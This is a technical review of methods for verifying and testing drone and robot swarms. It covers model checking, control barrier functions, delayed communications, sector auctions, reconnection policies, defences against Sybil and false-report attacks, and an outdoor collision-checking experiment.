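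The property to check was that every robot eventually reconnects, however often it loses contact. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, expresses this as "G F connected". G means "at every moment" and F means "at some later moment", so the formula requires that, at every moment, the robot will be connected at some later moment. A program called a model checker then examines every possible run from every starting state and, if the property fails, prints a run that violates it.

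The result depended on how the model timed the robots' moves. When robots took turns to move, or moved at unrelated speeds, the property failed even for two robots. Dixon and colleagues judged these models unrealistic because real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their connections several times during each step. When all the robots moved at once, the property held for two robots on every grid tested but failed for three. In one failing run, robots 1 and 2 drive north together while robot 3 drives south and loses contact after one step. Robot 3 turns round and follows the others at the same speed forever. Robots 1 and 2 still have each other as neighbours, so neither turns back.

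Increasing the radio range did not remove the failure, and neither did requiring two neighbours instead of one. Dixon and colleagues also reproduced the failing runs in an ordinary simulation. The flaw was already known, and Nembrini, who invented the rule, had designed a successor called beta to fix it, but the model checker found the flaw without anyone having to guess which starting positions would expose it.

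A model checker tests only the property it is given, and "every robot reconnects" does not guarantee that the whole swarm reconnects. Dixon and colleagues point out that a swarm of four or more robots could satisfy this property after splitting in two, since each robot would still have a neighbour in its own group. If a ridge split ten drones into two groups of five, the swarm would pass the check even if the groups never met again.

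### How the number of states grows

On an n × n grid, each robot has n × n × 4 × 2 possible states, for its square, direction and mode. With r robots, the total is this number to the power r. The last row of the table extends the formula to ten robots.

| Robots | States on a 5 × 5 grid | States on an 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 8 million | 134 million |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

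With all robots moving at once, the check took under a second for two robots and more than an hour for three on a 6 × 6 grid. Faster computers help only a little, because on the smallest grid each extra robot multiplies the number of states by 200.

The usual way to reduce the number of states is abstraction, which leaves out details that should not affect the property being checked. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) recorded positions relative to a reference instead of to the grid. On a grid that wraps round, moving the whole swarm by one square does not affect the property, so this could cut the states on a 5 × 5 grid by a factor of up to 25. With the full reduction, three robots would have 320,000 states, but ten would still have about 4 × 10²¹.

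Engineers can also split the proof into two steps. In *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds (2019) first verified each vehicle's design against its specification, then verified the swarm using the combined specifications rather than the full designs. They applied this method to large swarms of simple robots and small swarms of autonomous sea vessels. The swarm proof therefore depends on the quality of the specifications. If a vessel's specification omits the case of a dead engine with a working radio, the failure that caused Winfield and Nembrini's robots to anchor their swarm, the swarm proof omits it too.

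### Proofs for swarms of any size

A proof for a swarm of ten drones does not cover the nine that remain if one runs low on battery. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, looked for results that hold for any number of robots. Their model follows one robot in full detail. For the others, it records only which states contain at least one robot, not how many, so one finite model can represent swarms of any size.

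If the property holds in this model, it holds for every swarm, but a failure may be false because the model also allows some combinations of events that no real swarm could produce. The method then searches for a cutoff, a number of robots beyond which adding more cannot change the result. Some swarm rules have no cutoff, so the search may never end.

For the alpha rule on a 5 × 5 grid, the cutoff was three robots. A swarm of three fails the check, so every larger swarm fails too. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes. Without the cutoff, checking swarms one size at a time took 197 seconds for five robots and ran out of time for seven. The model left out collision avoidance, which this method cannot handle.

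Some behaviours appear only when a swarm is large enough. In a second paper that year, *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio defined an emergence threshold as a number of robots at or above which a property always holds. Their procedure calculates how many robots are enough to produce every pattern of behaviour that matters for the property. A model checker then tests whether the property holds in a swarm of that size, and the result applies to all larger swarms. Unlike the search for a cutoff, this procedure always ends with an answer.

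They applied it to a simplified version of the beta rule on a 5 × 5 grid, to check whether every robot knows it will eventually stay connected to all the others for good. The calculated number was 16, and the property fails for 16 robots, so it also fails for every larger swarm. Sixteen robots on a 25-square grid are very different from ten drones over a forest, but simulation could not have ruled out the property for every larger swarm.

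A failed check means that at least one bad run exists, but that run may be very unlikely. Probabilistic model checkers calculate how likely bad runs are. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt used one in *Probabilistic Verification of an Ant-Based Swarming Algorithm* to analyse flying vehicles that search for a target in a way inspired by foraging ants. Researchers at Imperial College London later built tools that check probabilistic behaviour in swarms of any size, and in 2020 they extended the work to swarms with faults.

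### Guaranteeing separation with barrier functions

Grid models are too coarse to prove separation, since two drones can collide inside one square. A control barrier function works with actual distances and speeds. Let d be the distance between two drones and D the safe distance. The simplest barrier function, which *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) takes as its starting point, is:

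h = d² − D²

The drones are separated as long as h is not negative. To keep it that way, the software enforces a limit on how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the constant γ. As the drones get closer, h shrinks and so does the rate at which h is allowed to fall, which reaches zero at the safe distance.

Suppose D is 10 metres, γ is 2 per second, and two drones are closing head-on at 20 metres a second. At 30 metres apart, h is 800 and may fall by up to 1,600 a second. It is falling by 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200, so the drones can keep their speed. At 24 metres, h is 476 and may fall by only 952 a second, but it is falling by 960, so the drones must slow down.

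Starting to brake at 24 metres apart is too late for real drones, which cannot change speed instantly. If each can brake at 4 metres per second squared, they need 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop closing, but they have only 14 metres before they reach the safe distance. They would still be closing at about 13 metres a second when they reached it.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, therefore built the braking limits into h:

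h = √(2 × (a₁ + a₂) × (d − D)) − closing speed

Here a₁ and a₂ are the maximum accelerations of the two drones. The square root is the highest closing speed from which they can still stop at the safe distance. In the example, h reaches zero at 35 metres, which leaves exactly the 25 metres they need to stop.

Wang and colleagues proved that if every pair of robots obeys a limit on how fast this h may fall, no pair gets closer than the safe distance. If the mission's command would break the limit, the software replaces it with the closest command that would not. A drone searching its strip would fly normally until a neighbour came too close. Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on four wheeled robots. The proof treats each robot as a point that can reach its maximum acceleration instantly, and it requires accurate measurements of each neighbour's relative position and velocity.

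### How drones share the duty to avoid

The limit applies to the combined acceleration of a pair, so the two drones have to divide the braking between them. Wang and colleagues give each robot a share in proportion to its maximum acceleration. If drone A can brake at 6 metres per second squared and drone B at 2, A does three quarters of the braking and B one quarter. When the pair needs to brake at a combined 4, A brakes at 3 and B at 1. Because the shares always add up to the whole, the drones do not need to agree on a split during an encounter. If a neighbour's limits are unknown, a robot can estimate them from how the neighbour moves.

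The guarantee fails if one drone does not do its share of the braking. In the head-on example, if one drone has a fault and flies straight on, the other supplies only half the expected braking, and they reach the safe distance still closing at about 14 metres a second. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, assume that people near robots will not do their share either. The robot takes on the whole duty of keeping them apart and subtracts the person's greatest possible acceleration from its own braking. If a drone does the same for a faulty drone of its own type, the subtraction leaves no braking, so it can stay safe only by never approaching the faulty one.

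Working drones can also come too close when three of them meet. Suppose drones must stay 10 metres apart, and drone 2 is hovering while drones 1 and 3 fly towards it from opposite sides. Drones 1 and 3 are each 14 metres from drone 2 and flying at 7.5 metres a second, and all three can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared. Each pair looks safe on its own, because two drones accelerating away from each other can cancel a closing speed of 8 metres a second within the 4 metres to spare. But drone 2 cannot back away from drone 1 without moving towards drone 3. If it stays put, drones 1 and 3 each need 7 metres to stop and have only 4. As long as all three stay at the same height, at least one pair will come within 10 metres, whatever they do.

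Wu and colleagues proved that such situations exist for any three robots using pairwise barriers of this type. They also proved that if a designer assumes weaker brakes than the robots have, no fixed reduction prevents them in rows of every length. To rule out this kind of conflict for ten drones in a row, the designer would have to assume at most a ninth of the real braking, which would increase the 25-metre stopping distance to at least 225 metres.

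In the simulated warehouse, where people walked about without regard for the robots, robots came closer than a required distance in 20% to 70% of runs, always after two or more constraints had come into conflict. The median intrusion was only 10% to 17% of the required distance. Drones searching separate strips should meet such conflicts much less often, except near a shared landing area, where several arrive at once.

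*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) gives a safety proof for swarms whose drones may drop out or join during a flight. Each drone stays on its own side of the midpoint between itself and every neighbour it senses. Losing a drone only removes a constraint, so the survivors remain safe. The proof holds only if new drones appear at a safe distance and every drone's software finds a permitted position at every step. Noise in the position data can push two drones so close that the proof no longer applies. The model removes a lost drone at once, whereas a real one may fall through the drones below.

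### The cost of old data

Suppose the two drones closing at 20 metres a second act on a distance measured half a second ago. They are now 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres closer than their software calculates, so they must start braking at 45 metres instead of 35.

A drone that knows its own current position can reduce this margin by estimating where its neighbour is now from the position and velocity the neighbour reported. The remaining error comes from any acceleration since the message. At 4 metres per second squared, this is at most ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 metres after half a second. The neighbour may also be flying 2 metres a second faster than it reported, and stopping from 22 metres a second instead of 20 takes another 5 metres. After three seconds, the gap between heartbeats in the earlier example, the position error alone could be 18 metres.

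Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, provide the strongest recent guarantee for drones with old data. Each drone draws a sphere around its neighbour's predicted position. The sphere contains every place the neighbour could have reached since its last message, which engineers call its reachable set. The barrier function is then:

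h = (distance to the predicted position)² − (D + ½ × greatest acceleration × age²)²

The margin grows with the age of the data and shrinks back when a new message arrives. Book and Bradley proved that the drones never come closer than D, on several conditions:

- Every drone knows its own state exactly, and no drone exceeds the stated acceleration.
- The data never become older than a fixed limit, which was five seconds in the simulations.
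- The software can always find a command that satisfies all the constraints.
- Whenever a new message arrives, the pair's positions and speeds already meet the barrier condition.

The last two conditions are hard to meet. With the simulations' acceleration limit of 1.5 metres per second squared, a sphere grows to a radius of almost 19 metres in five seconds, and a drone surrounded by such spheres may have no permitted command left. Book and Bradley therefore have each drone estimate how uncertain its neighbours are about its position and send an update before the uncertainty becomes a problem. The final condition could fail if a neighbour has turned towards the drone since last sending a message, and the proof assumes this has not happened.

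In simulations with up to 16 drones flying at no more than 2 metres a second, this method had no collisions and used 77.5% fewer messages than sending at fixed intervals or after each large change. The other methods that exchanged messages also had no collisions, even at one update a second, so the result is better evidence that the method saves radio traffic than that it improves safety. The simulations also assumed an ideal network, whereas in the field a ridge can stop an update from reaching a neighbouring drone even if it is sent on time.

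*Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (2026) relies on the radio in a similar way. Its drones work disconnected and reconnect when the error in their estimates nears the limit at which they can still prove safety, so a link must be available at that moment. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) includes delays and random message loss in its model. It gives a minimum probability of staying safe, which is weaker than certainty but more realistic for a radio that loses messages.

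Simulations give an idea of how much delay drones can tolerate, but no guarantee. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested 150 drones with delays of one to five seconds. The success rate fell from about 96% to just above 92% in two scenarios, and noticeably more in a third, where drones flew straight at each other and had little time to react. Drones can tolerate much less delay during fast manoeuvres. The agile drones in *RVC-NMPC* (2025), which used a different avoidance method, coped with delays of up to 50 milliseconds. Longer delays would require a larger safe distance.

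### What a proof covers

Every proof described here is about a model, so its result may not apply if the real swarm differs from the model in a way that matters, even though the mathematics is correct. For example, an analysis of broadcast times in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) found that each member of the swarm received on average only about 60% of the expected messages over the mesh network.

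A heavy payload, a weak battery or a tailwind can also leave a drone with less braking than the model assumes. Wu and colleagues simulated a heavy drone flying towards a walking person while its software used the braking figure for a stronger type of drone. With a high value of γ, which lets a drone brake late, it broke the one-metre limit in 48% of encounters. With the lowest value, it never did, and with the correct braking figure it kept the limit at every setting. A lower γ can therefore give some protection against a wrong model, but it makes drones slow down earlier than necessary.

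The flight software can also differ from the model. Wu and colleagues' proof treats time as continuous, but their simulated robots updated their commands every 0.05 seconds, and the proof does not bound what can happen between updates. Model checking has a similar gap because it checks the rule, not the code that implements it. Abeywickrama, Jones and colleagues (2024) therefore combine model checking with simulation and tests on real robots.

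A barrier function also protects a drone only while every command passes through it. Suppose the ten drones over the forest fly at ten different heights, and each has a lost-link routine that sends it straight down. If that routine bypasses the barrier function, a drone that loses contact will descend through the heights of the drones below it with no guarantee of separation.

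## Simulated missions with failing drones and links

A barrier function can keep two drones apart, but it does not ensure that the swarm finishes its search. Researchers rely mostly on simulation to find out whether a swarm still completes its mission after losing drones or radio links. For *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley surveyed 330 conference papers that proposed new ways to control swarms, verify them or manage their tasks. Only 8% reported any outdoor experiment, and only 1%, about three papers, reported flying more than three drones outdoors. The papers came from four conferences over five years. One of the four specialises in control theory, where flight tests are rare, so journal papers may report outdoor experiments somewhat more often.

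In simulation, a researcher can make the same drone fail at the same second in a hundred runs, which would be too expensive with real drones. But a simulated radio fails only in the ways that somebody programmed, so the results depend on how the failures were modeled as well as on the algorithm being tested.

### Auctioning a lost drone's sectors

When drone 4 turns for home in the forest, other drones have to take over the rest of its strip. Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, have the drones bid for the unfinished work:

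1. Before the search, the software divides the area into sectors and deals them out to the drones in turn.
2. Each drone flies back and forth over its sectors in parallel lines. A simulated repulsive force steers it away from any neighbour that comes too close.
3. If a drone reports a fault, such as a failing battery, it gives up all its sectors at once.
4. Every working drone calculates a bid for each free sector. The lowest bid wins, as long as the bidder has enough budget left.
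5. A drone that detects a person stops and calls the three nearest drones, which form a triangle around the spot. The swarm confirms the find only if all the verifying drones that still work agree.

With the constants from the simulation, and distances in metres, the formula is:

bid = 2 × (1 + distance to the sector / 10)

Suppose drone 4 fails and gives up sectors A and B, and three drones are near enough to bid.

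| | Distance to A | Bid for A | Distance to B | Bid for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 3 | 3 m | 2.6 | 4 m | 2.8 |
| Drone 5 | 6 m | 3.2 | 5 m | 3.0 |
| Drone 7 | 9 m | 3.8 | 10 m | 4.0 |

Suppose each drone has a budget of 5, and its winning bids are deducted from that budget. Drone 3 wins sector A with the lowest bid, 2.6. That leaves it with 2.4, less than its bid of 2.8 for sector B, so drone 5 wins B with a bid of 3.0. Because every drone uses the same bid formula, each sector goes to the nearest drone with enough budget left, and the budget limits how much extra work each drone takes on.

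Giacomossi and colleagues tested drone failures in a physics simulator that modelled palm-sized drones. The simulated forest measured 12 by 12 metres and had 64 sectors, each 1.5 metres square. In some configurations, one drone failed after 8 seconds, and in others a second drone also failed after 15 seconds. They ran each configuration 100 times.

| Drones | Target found and confirmed | Mean mission time | Mean time to reassign sectors |
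|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 721 s | – |
| 4 | 100% | 414 s | – |
| 8 | 99% | 223 s | – |
| 8, one fails | 97% | 307 s | 13.1 s |
| 8, two fail | 93% | 382 s | 17.7 s |

The swarm that lost two drones had six working for almost the entire mission. Based on the times for four and eight drones, six should need a little under 300 seconds, but the swarm took 382. Mission times varied widely between runs, so the size of this delay is uncertain. The success rate is also uncertain, because 93% in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 97%.

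Giacomossi and colleagues trace the failed missions to drones getting stuck. The repulsive force that prevents collisions sometimes trapped a verifying drone before it reached its place in the triangle, and the others kept waiting for its vote because the software had no time limit. This means the safety rule against collisions made the missions less reliable, though a time limit would be an easy fix.

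The unanimity rule can dismiss a real person as a false alarm, a problem the simulation did not show. If each of three drones independently has a 95% chance of spotting someone who is there, all three spot them 86% of the time. Under thick trees, with a 40% chance each, all three spot them only 6% of the time. A drone hovering over a known spot should do better than one flying past, but a rescue team would still want to check any sighting that two of the three drones confirmed.

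The time to reassign sectors is also optimistic. A single program ran the market for the whole swarm, whereas real drones would have to synchronise their records by radio, and the simulated radio lost no messages. Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge that delays and lost messages could slow the process and leave drones with conflicting records. The simulated drones also announced their own failures, which a drone that flies into a tree cannot do. If its neighbours wait five minutes for its claims to expire, reassignment takes five minutes rather than 13 seconds.

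The experiment included no other method of reassigning sectors, so it supports the claim that a swarm can recover by auction, but not that an auction works better than simpler rules. The extra work also fell unevenly on the surviving drones. On a scale where 0 means all drones share the work equally and 1 means one drone does everything, inequality rose from 0.10 to 0.27 when two drones failed. The drones that take on the most extra work would therefore tend to run out of battery first.

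### Predicting what silent neighbours are doing

An auction needs a working radio, but a drone whose radio fails can still estimate what its neighbours are doing from what it last received. In *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, Karakasis and Saad (2026) train neural networks to make these estimates.

Each drone condenses what it has sensed and received into three lists of 512 numbers. The map list describes the area covered, the task list determines the drone's next move, and the memory list summarises the flight so far. At every step, the drone broadcasts its map and task lists, and each receiver averages the lists that reach it. If a drone receives nothing, a neural network uses its memory list and current observations to predict the average message.

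The prediction goes into the task and memory lists but never into the map. A drone can therefore avoid an area where it expects a neighbour to be without marking that area as searched.

Karakasis and Saad trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a score. The score rose when the swarm covered new ground and fell when drones covered the same ground or came too close together. Training needs a central computer with access to the whole simulated area, but in flight each drone uses only its own information.

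In one simulation, three drones mapped a grid of 50 by 50 cells, with each link failing at random 30% of the time. The results are averages over ten runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Version | Area covered | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| All links always working | 92.4% | 10.3 |
| Full method, 30% link failure | 91.0% | 8.7 |
| No links at all | 83.4% | 31.9 |
| Memory removed | 81.9% | 41.5 |
| Prediction removed | 70.3% | 54.9 |

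Without prediction, the software replaced missing messages with zeros and treated them as real data, and the swarm did worse than one with no links at all. With the full method, coverage stayed between 90.9% and 92.6% as the failure rate varied from 0% to 50%.

That last result is less impressive than it looks, because a drone uses the prediction only when it has lost contact with both neighbours. Random failures cause this in 9% of steps at a 30% failure rate and in 25% at a 50% rate. The simulation draws these failures afresh at each step, so most of these losses of contact end within a step or two, whereas a ridge can block a link for minutes. The version with no links is a better guide to long losses of contact. It covered 8 percentage points less ground than the full method and had more than three times as many collisions. In a swarm of ten, a drone would more often lose contact with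 some of its neighbours than with all of them, and the method then makes no estimate for the missing ones.

The method also allows too many collisions to be used on its own. Even with the full method, three drones averaged 8.7 collisions per run, and the simulated flights evidently continued after them. Real drones would need a separate safeguard, such as Book and Bradley's barrier functions for outdated data. Karakasis and Saad compared their method only with reduced versions of itself and left comparison with rival methods to later work.

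### Reconnecting a swarm that has lost members

If a split lasts, the drones can move to close it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms*, trained a policy, meaning a rule that turns what a drone observes into its next move, to reconnect a swarm after many members fail at once. Each surviving drone takes account of up to eight working neighbours, up to three destroyed drones within radio range, and a meeting point that the swarm agreed on before the damage. A neural network weighs each of these as follows:

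influence = features × strength × (attraction − repulsion)

The features describe the relative position and speed of the neighbour or meeting point. Attraction and repulsion each lie between 0 and 1. For a distant neighbour with attraction 0.9, repulsion 0.1 and strength 2, the multiplier is 1.6. For a neighbour that is too close, with attraction 0.2 and repulsion 0.9, it is −1.4. The network adds up these influences and outputs a velocity after three rounds.

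Lin and colleagues trained the policy to imitate good examples. They ran several existing recovery methods on many damaged swarms and kept the fastest successful run for each swarm as an expert example. A second neural network learned to distinguish expert moves from the policy's, and the policy received a reward whenever this network classified its moves as expert. The policy also received a reward for reconnecting the swarm, with a larger reward if it did so quickly compared with the expert. Some of the recovery methods used information about the swarm's whole network, but the trained policy doesn't need it.

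Lin and colleagues trained the policy on swarms of 20 drones and then tested it, without further training, on swarms of up to 500. They simulated the destruction of between 5% and 95% of the drones, with 50 broken networks for each setting. The table gives averages for swarms of 100, 200 and 500, and includes four of the seven methods they compared with the policy. A collision means two drones came within 10 metres of each other.

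| Method | Swarms reconnected | Mean time | Collisions per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 100% | 20.1 s | 0.16 |
| DEMD (uses the whole network's layout) | 99.0% | 26.6 s | 0.96 |
| Flying to the centre | 99.8% | 28.9 s | 1.17 |
| SIDR (fixed local rules) | 47.2% | 49.4 s | 0.13 |
| HERO (fixed local rules) | 27.6% | 67.6 s | 0.81 |

Simply flying to the centre reconnected almost every swarm, so the learned policy's main advantage is reconnecting them about nine seconds sooner and with a seventh as many collisions. DEMD was faster in some of the most heavily damaged swarms, where an overview of the whole network helps find short routes.

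Each simulation run ended as soon as the surviving drones formed one network, so the results do not include the strips they abandoned to reconnect or the time they needed to spread out again. If a swarm is watching a coast, pulling every drone towards the middle could leave parts of the coast unwatched.

### Where the reconnection model would break down

Lin and colleagues state their simplifying assumptions: all drones fly in one layer over ground with no obstacles, any two drones within 120 metres can communicate, all the damage happens before recovery starts, and the surviving drones have the last positions of nearby destroyed drones. Each assumption would cause problems in a forest or a city.

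In hilly forest, climbing is often the quickest way to restore a link across a ridge, but the policy controls only horizontal movement. In a city, a tower may block the straight course to the meeting point.

The disk-shaped radio range is probably the most misleading assumption, because it means that moving closer always restores contact, and the policy learned under that assumption. A real office block can cut the link between two drones 40 metres apart, while two drones above the same long street may communicate from much further away. Two halves of a swarm could arrive near the meeting point, hover on opposite sides of a building and remain disconnected.

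Simulating a single damage event models an explosion better than a long search, in which drones' batteries run out one by one. The cause of the damage may also persist. If heat from a burning warehouse brings down the drones in the middle of a swarm, the meeting point may be over the fire, and the surviving drones would fly into it.

The policy also needs to distinguish destroyed drones from working drones that have lost contact, and radio silence alone is not enough to do this. Over a forest, many silent drones will be flying normally behind a hill. If the software marks one of these as destroyed, it treats the drone as motionless at its last position, although after 20 seconds at 10 metres a second the drone could be 200 metres away.

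Lin and colleagues tested how much the policy depends on these inputs by removing them one at a time. Without the positions of destroyed drones, the share of 500-drone swarms that reconnected fell by 43 percentage points, and without the meeting point it fell by 64. For 100-drone swarms, the drops were only 4 and 13 points, so a swarm of ten might depend on these inputs less. With a typical position error of 10 metres, 99.8% of swarms still reconnected, though they took 21.3 seconds instead of 17.9. Delays of up to half a second in neighbours' data added less than half a second to the reconnection time.

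The simulated drones can also change velocity instantly. A real drone flying at 10 metres a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop, which is more than the 10-metre distance that counts as a collision. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that such simplifications can hide crashes. In 2,290 simulated missions inside buildings, caves and similar spaces, the drones moved as simple points and none hit an obstacle. In 60 missions with a model of a real 27-gram quadcopter, including the lag of its motors, eight drones crashed. The drones overshot by 6 to 8 centimetres in narrow passages because their safety software assumed that they could stop at once.

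### Members that send false information

Byzantine theory gives the number of faulty members a group can tolerate, but not how much of a search one faulty member can disrupt. Researchers measure this disruption by attacking simulated swarms and testing defences.

In *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020) simulated a swarm that circles a target to guard it. Each drone keeps a set distance from the target and moves away from its nearest neighbour. The drones do not communicate, so they cannot tell an intruder from a member of the swarm. In 9,072 runs, Wolf and colleagues let two to eight intruders mix with the swarm and measured the widest gap in the ring. With two intruders, this gap averaged 23.5% of the circle for a swarm of eight guards and 6.5% for a swarm of 64.

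In an undisturbed ring, eight evenly spaced guards are 12.5% of the circle apart and 64 guards are 1.6% apart, so intruders roughly doubled the normal gap in the small swarm and quadrupled it in the large one. Guards that put more weight on spreading out than on keeping their distance from the target left no opening, at least in the simulation. Wolf and colleagues did not track collisions, which they expect to increase in denser swarms.

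Mahesh and colleagues studied Sybil attacks, in which one compromised drone poses as several members that do not exist. The drones in their study explore a space together, share their maps and tell each other which area they will explore next. The fake members claim areas and report false maps, so the real drones stay away from places that nobody has searched.

An undisturbed team of eight drones explored 99.8% of the space. With one compromised drone, eight fake members and no defence, the team left an average of 25% unexplored. The attack left 45% unexplored in offices and 35% in tunnels, but only 12% in warehouses and 8% in forests, where drones have more ways into each area. In one office, a team facing four fake members stopped after 233 seconds with 72% explored. Its maps showed no remaining work, so it would have reported the search complete.

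The main defence is an audit. Each drone records who reported each part of its map and checks those reports against what it later observes. It then estimates how often each member is wrong and rejects a member if the probability that its error rate exceeds 2% is above 99%. Suppose a drone has checked 100 small map cells reported by another member, and treats all error rates as equally likely at first. If five of the cells were wrong, the probability is 98.4%, which is not enough to reject the member. If six were wrong, it is 99.6%, and the drone deletes everything that member reported.

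The audit alone brought exploration back to between 99.4% and 99.8%. But more careful fake members still left 3,000 to 4,800 false cells in each map, compared with about 60 without an attacker. The number of false cells fell to the normal level only when drones ignored every member whose physical presence they had not confirmed, either by seeing it themselves or through two trusted witnesses. Two compromised drones working together could still get past this check, probably by vouching for each other's fakes, and left 1,386 false cells per map. Another rule, which ties each visible drone to a single identity, stopped fakes from posing as real drones nearby.

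With no attacker present, these checks increased the time the team needed to explore 90% of the space from 134 to 155 seconds. In all 2,350 missions, a teammate wrongly rejected an honest drone only twice.

The defences suit buildings better than a forest search, because drones in a building often cross paths. Ten drones on separate strips seldom see each other or fly over the same ground, so an audit would have almost nothing to check, and a rule that ignores unconfirmed members would discard most of the honest reports. An operator could overlap some strips to allow checks, but this would take extra flying time. Mahesh and colleagues also did not test a compromised drone that lies under its own name, the case closest to the drone with the broken camera that reports strip 7 as searched.

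Signed messages would keep invented members out, but they need keys that the operator hands out before the flight.

False reports can also spread through honest drones. In some swarms, each drone adjusts its report to agree with its neighbours, which helps to smooth out sensor errors. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models drones that do this when deciding whether a target is present. In the model, malicious drones, however few, can mislead most of the honest ones by falsifying more than half of their own reports. A majority vote then fails because drones have copied each other and their reports are no longer independent. The proposed method predicts how far the errors have spread and corrects for them, with almost 100% accuracy in simulation. But it collects every report at a fusion centre, which a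 swarm cut off from its ground station would not have. Drones without one could instead pass on their original sightings alongside their adjusted reports, so that others can count each sighting only once.

### Training a shared detector

A detector trained to spot people in summer forests may miss them in snow. Drones could improve it together by training on their own pictures and exchanging only the resulting changes to the model, which takes much less radio capacity than sending the pictures. In this method, called federated learning, a server usually combines the changes. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) applies this server-based form to drone images. Without a server, each drone would average its model with its neighbours' models, much as the four drones in a row averaged their headings, and the models could drift apart when links failed.

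*FLAIR* (2026) offers some evidence on lost links, though from simulated moving devices rather than drones. It groups the devices into clusters that change as they move. Across five movement patterns, limited radio range caused occasional disconnections, but accuracy stayed within 2% of what stationary devices reached. A search depends on more than average accuracy, however. If two halves of a swarm train separately for an hour, their detectors could score equally well overall and still disagree about the same picture, so the drones would need a rule for deciding which detector to trust.

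## An outdoor test of collision checking over an unreliable radio network

Phillips, Tran and Bradley, whose survey found few outdoor experiments, ran one for the same paper, *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. They flew eight drones that used radio messages to avoid each other, and measured how many of the messages were lost.

The eight identical quadcopters were about 45 centimetres across. Each carried a Raspberry Pi 4 computer, which is the size of a credit card, and a cheap, low-power XBee radio that forms a mesh network with other XBee radios. A second, long-range radio linked each drone only to the ground control station. Phillips and colleagues first wrote their program in Python, but it could not do the calculations in time, and the XBee radios made a centralised version too unreliable. They rewrote the program in C++ and ran it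 on every drone.

### How each drone checks for a collision

Every half second, each drone calculates its reachable set for the next 4 seconds, simplified to a box:

1. The drone reads its position and velocity and works out the box that contains everywhere it could be during those 4 seconds if it carries on as it is.
2. It broadcasts the box, along with the time at which the box expires.
3. When a box arrives from a neighbour, the drone discards it if it has expired.
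4. Otherwise, the drone compares it with its own latest box. If the two overlap, the drone brakes and hovers.

The boxes allow for errors of 1.5 metres in position and 1.5 metres a second in speed. For a drone flying east at its top speed of 10 metres a second, the box reaches 1.5 + 4 × 11.5 = 47.5 metres ahead and 1.5 + 4 × 1.5 = 7.5 metres to each side. If two drones flew head-on at that speed, their boxes would start to overlap when they were 95 metres apart, almost 5 seconds before they met.

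A hovering drone's box also extends 7.5 metres in every direction, so drones flying at heights 5 metres apart, as in the forest example, would set off the alarm whenever one passed over another. Each box covers all 4 seconds at once, so two drones that would cross the same point 3 seconds apart both brake unnecessarily.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) presented the method in *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*. They proved that if each box contains every position its drone can reach, and two unexpired boxes do not overlap, the drones cannot collide before either box expires. In one of their logs, a drone checked a neighbour's box 1.651 seconds before it expired. After subtracting 6 milliseconds for possible errors in the two clocks, the drone calculated that it was safe from that neighbour for 1.645 seconds.

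The proof assumes that each box contains every position its drone can reach. Tran and colleagues calculated each box 2 seconds ahead from the drone's current command, although the drone updated that command five times a second. The outdoor version likewise projects the drone's current motion forward for 4 seconds. A hovering drone that accelerates at 4 metres per second squared to its top speed of 10 metres per second can be 27.5 metres away after 4 seconds, far outside its box. Its neighbours are protected only if they receive its next box in time. Book and Bradley's growing spheres allow for such a change of course. The outdoor version also drops the minimum distance that Tran and colleagues required between two drones and checks only whether the boxes overlap.

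### Tighter boxes take longer to compute

A drone that starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared covers 16 metres in 4 seconds and reaches a speed of 8 metres per second. A program that treats the 4 seconds as a single step has to assume the highest speed throughout, which gives 4 × 8 = 32 metres. With two steps of 2 seconds, it can use 4 metres per second for the first and 8 for the second, which gives 24 metres. Four steps give 20 metres and eight give 18. The estimate is never too small, and doubling the number of steps halves the excess.

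Engineers call this an anytime algorithm because it has a usable answer after the first round and keeps improving it until time runs out. *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) uses the same approach for racing cars and notes that engineers traditionally computed reachable sets before a mission because the calculations took so much computation.

More computing time means fewer false alarms. In one comparison by Phillips and colleagues, the boxes of two drones overlapped after 1 millisecond of computing but not after 50 milliseconds, with the same positions and speeds. But after about 4 milliseconds, further rounds of computing changed the box by less than the 1.5-metre position error, so the researchers set the limit at 5 milliseconds.

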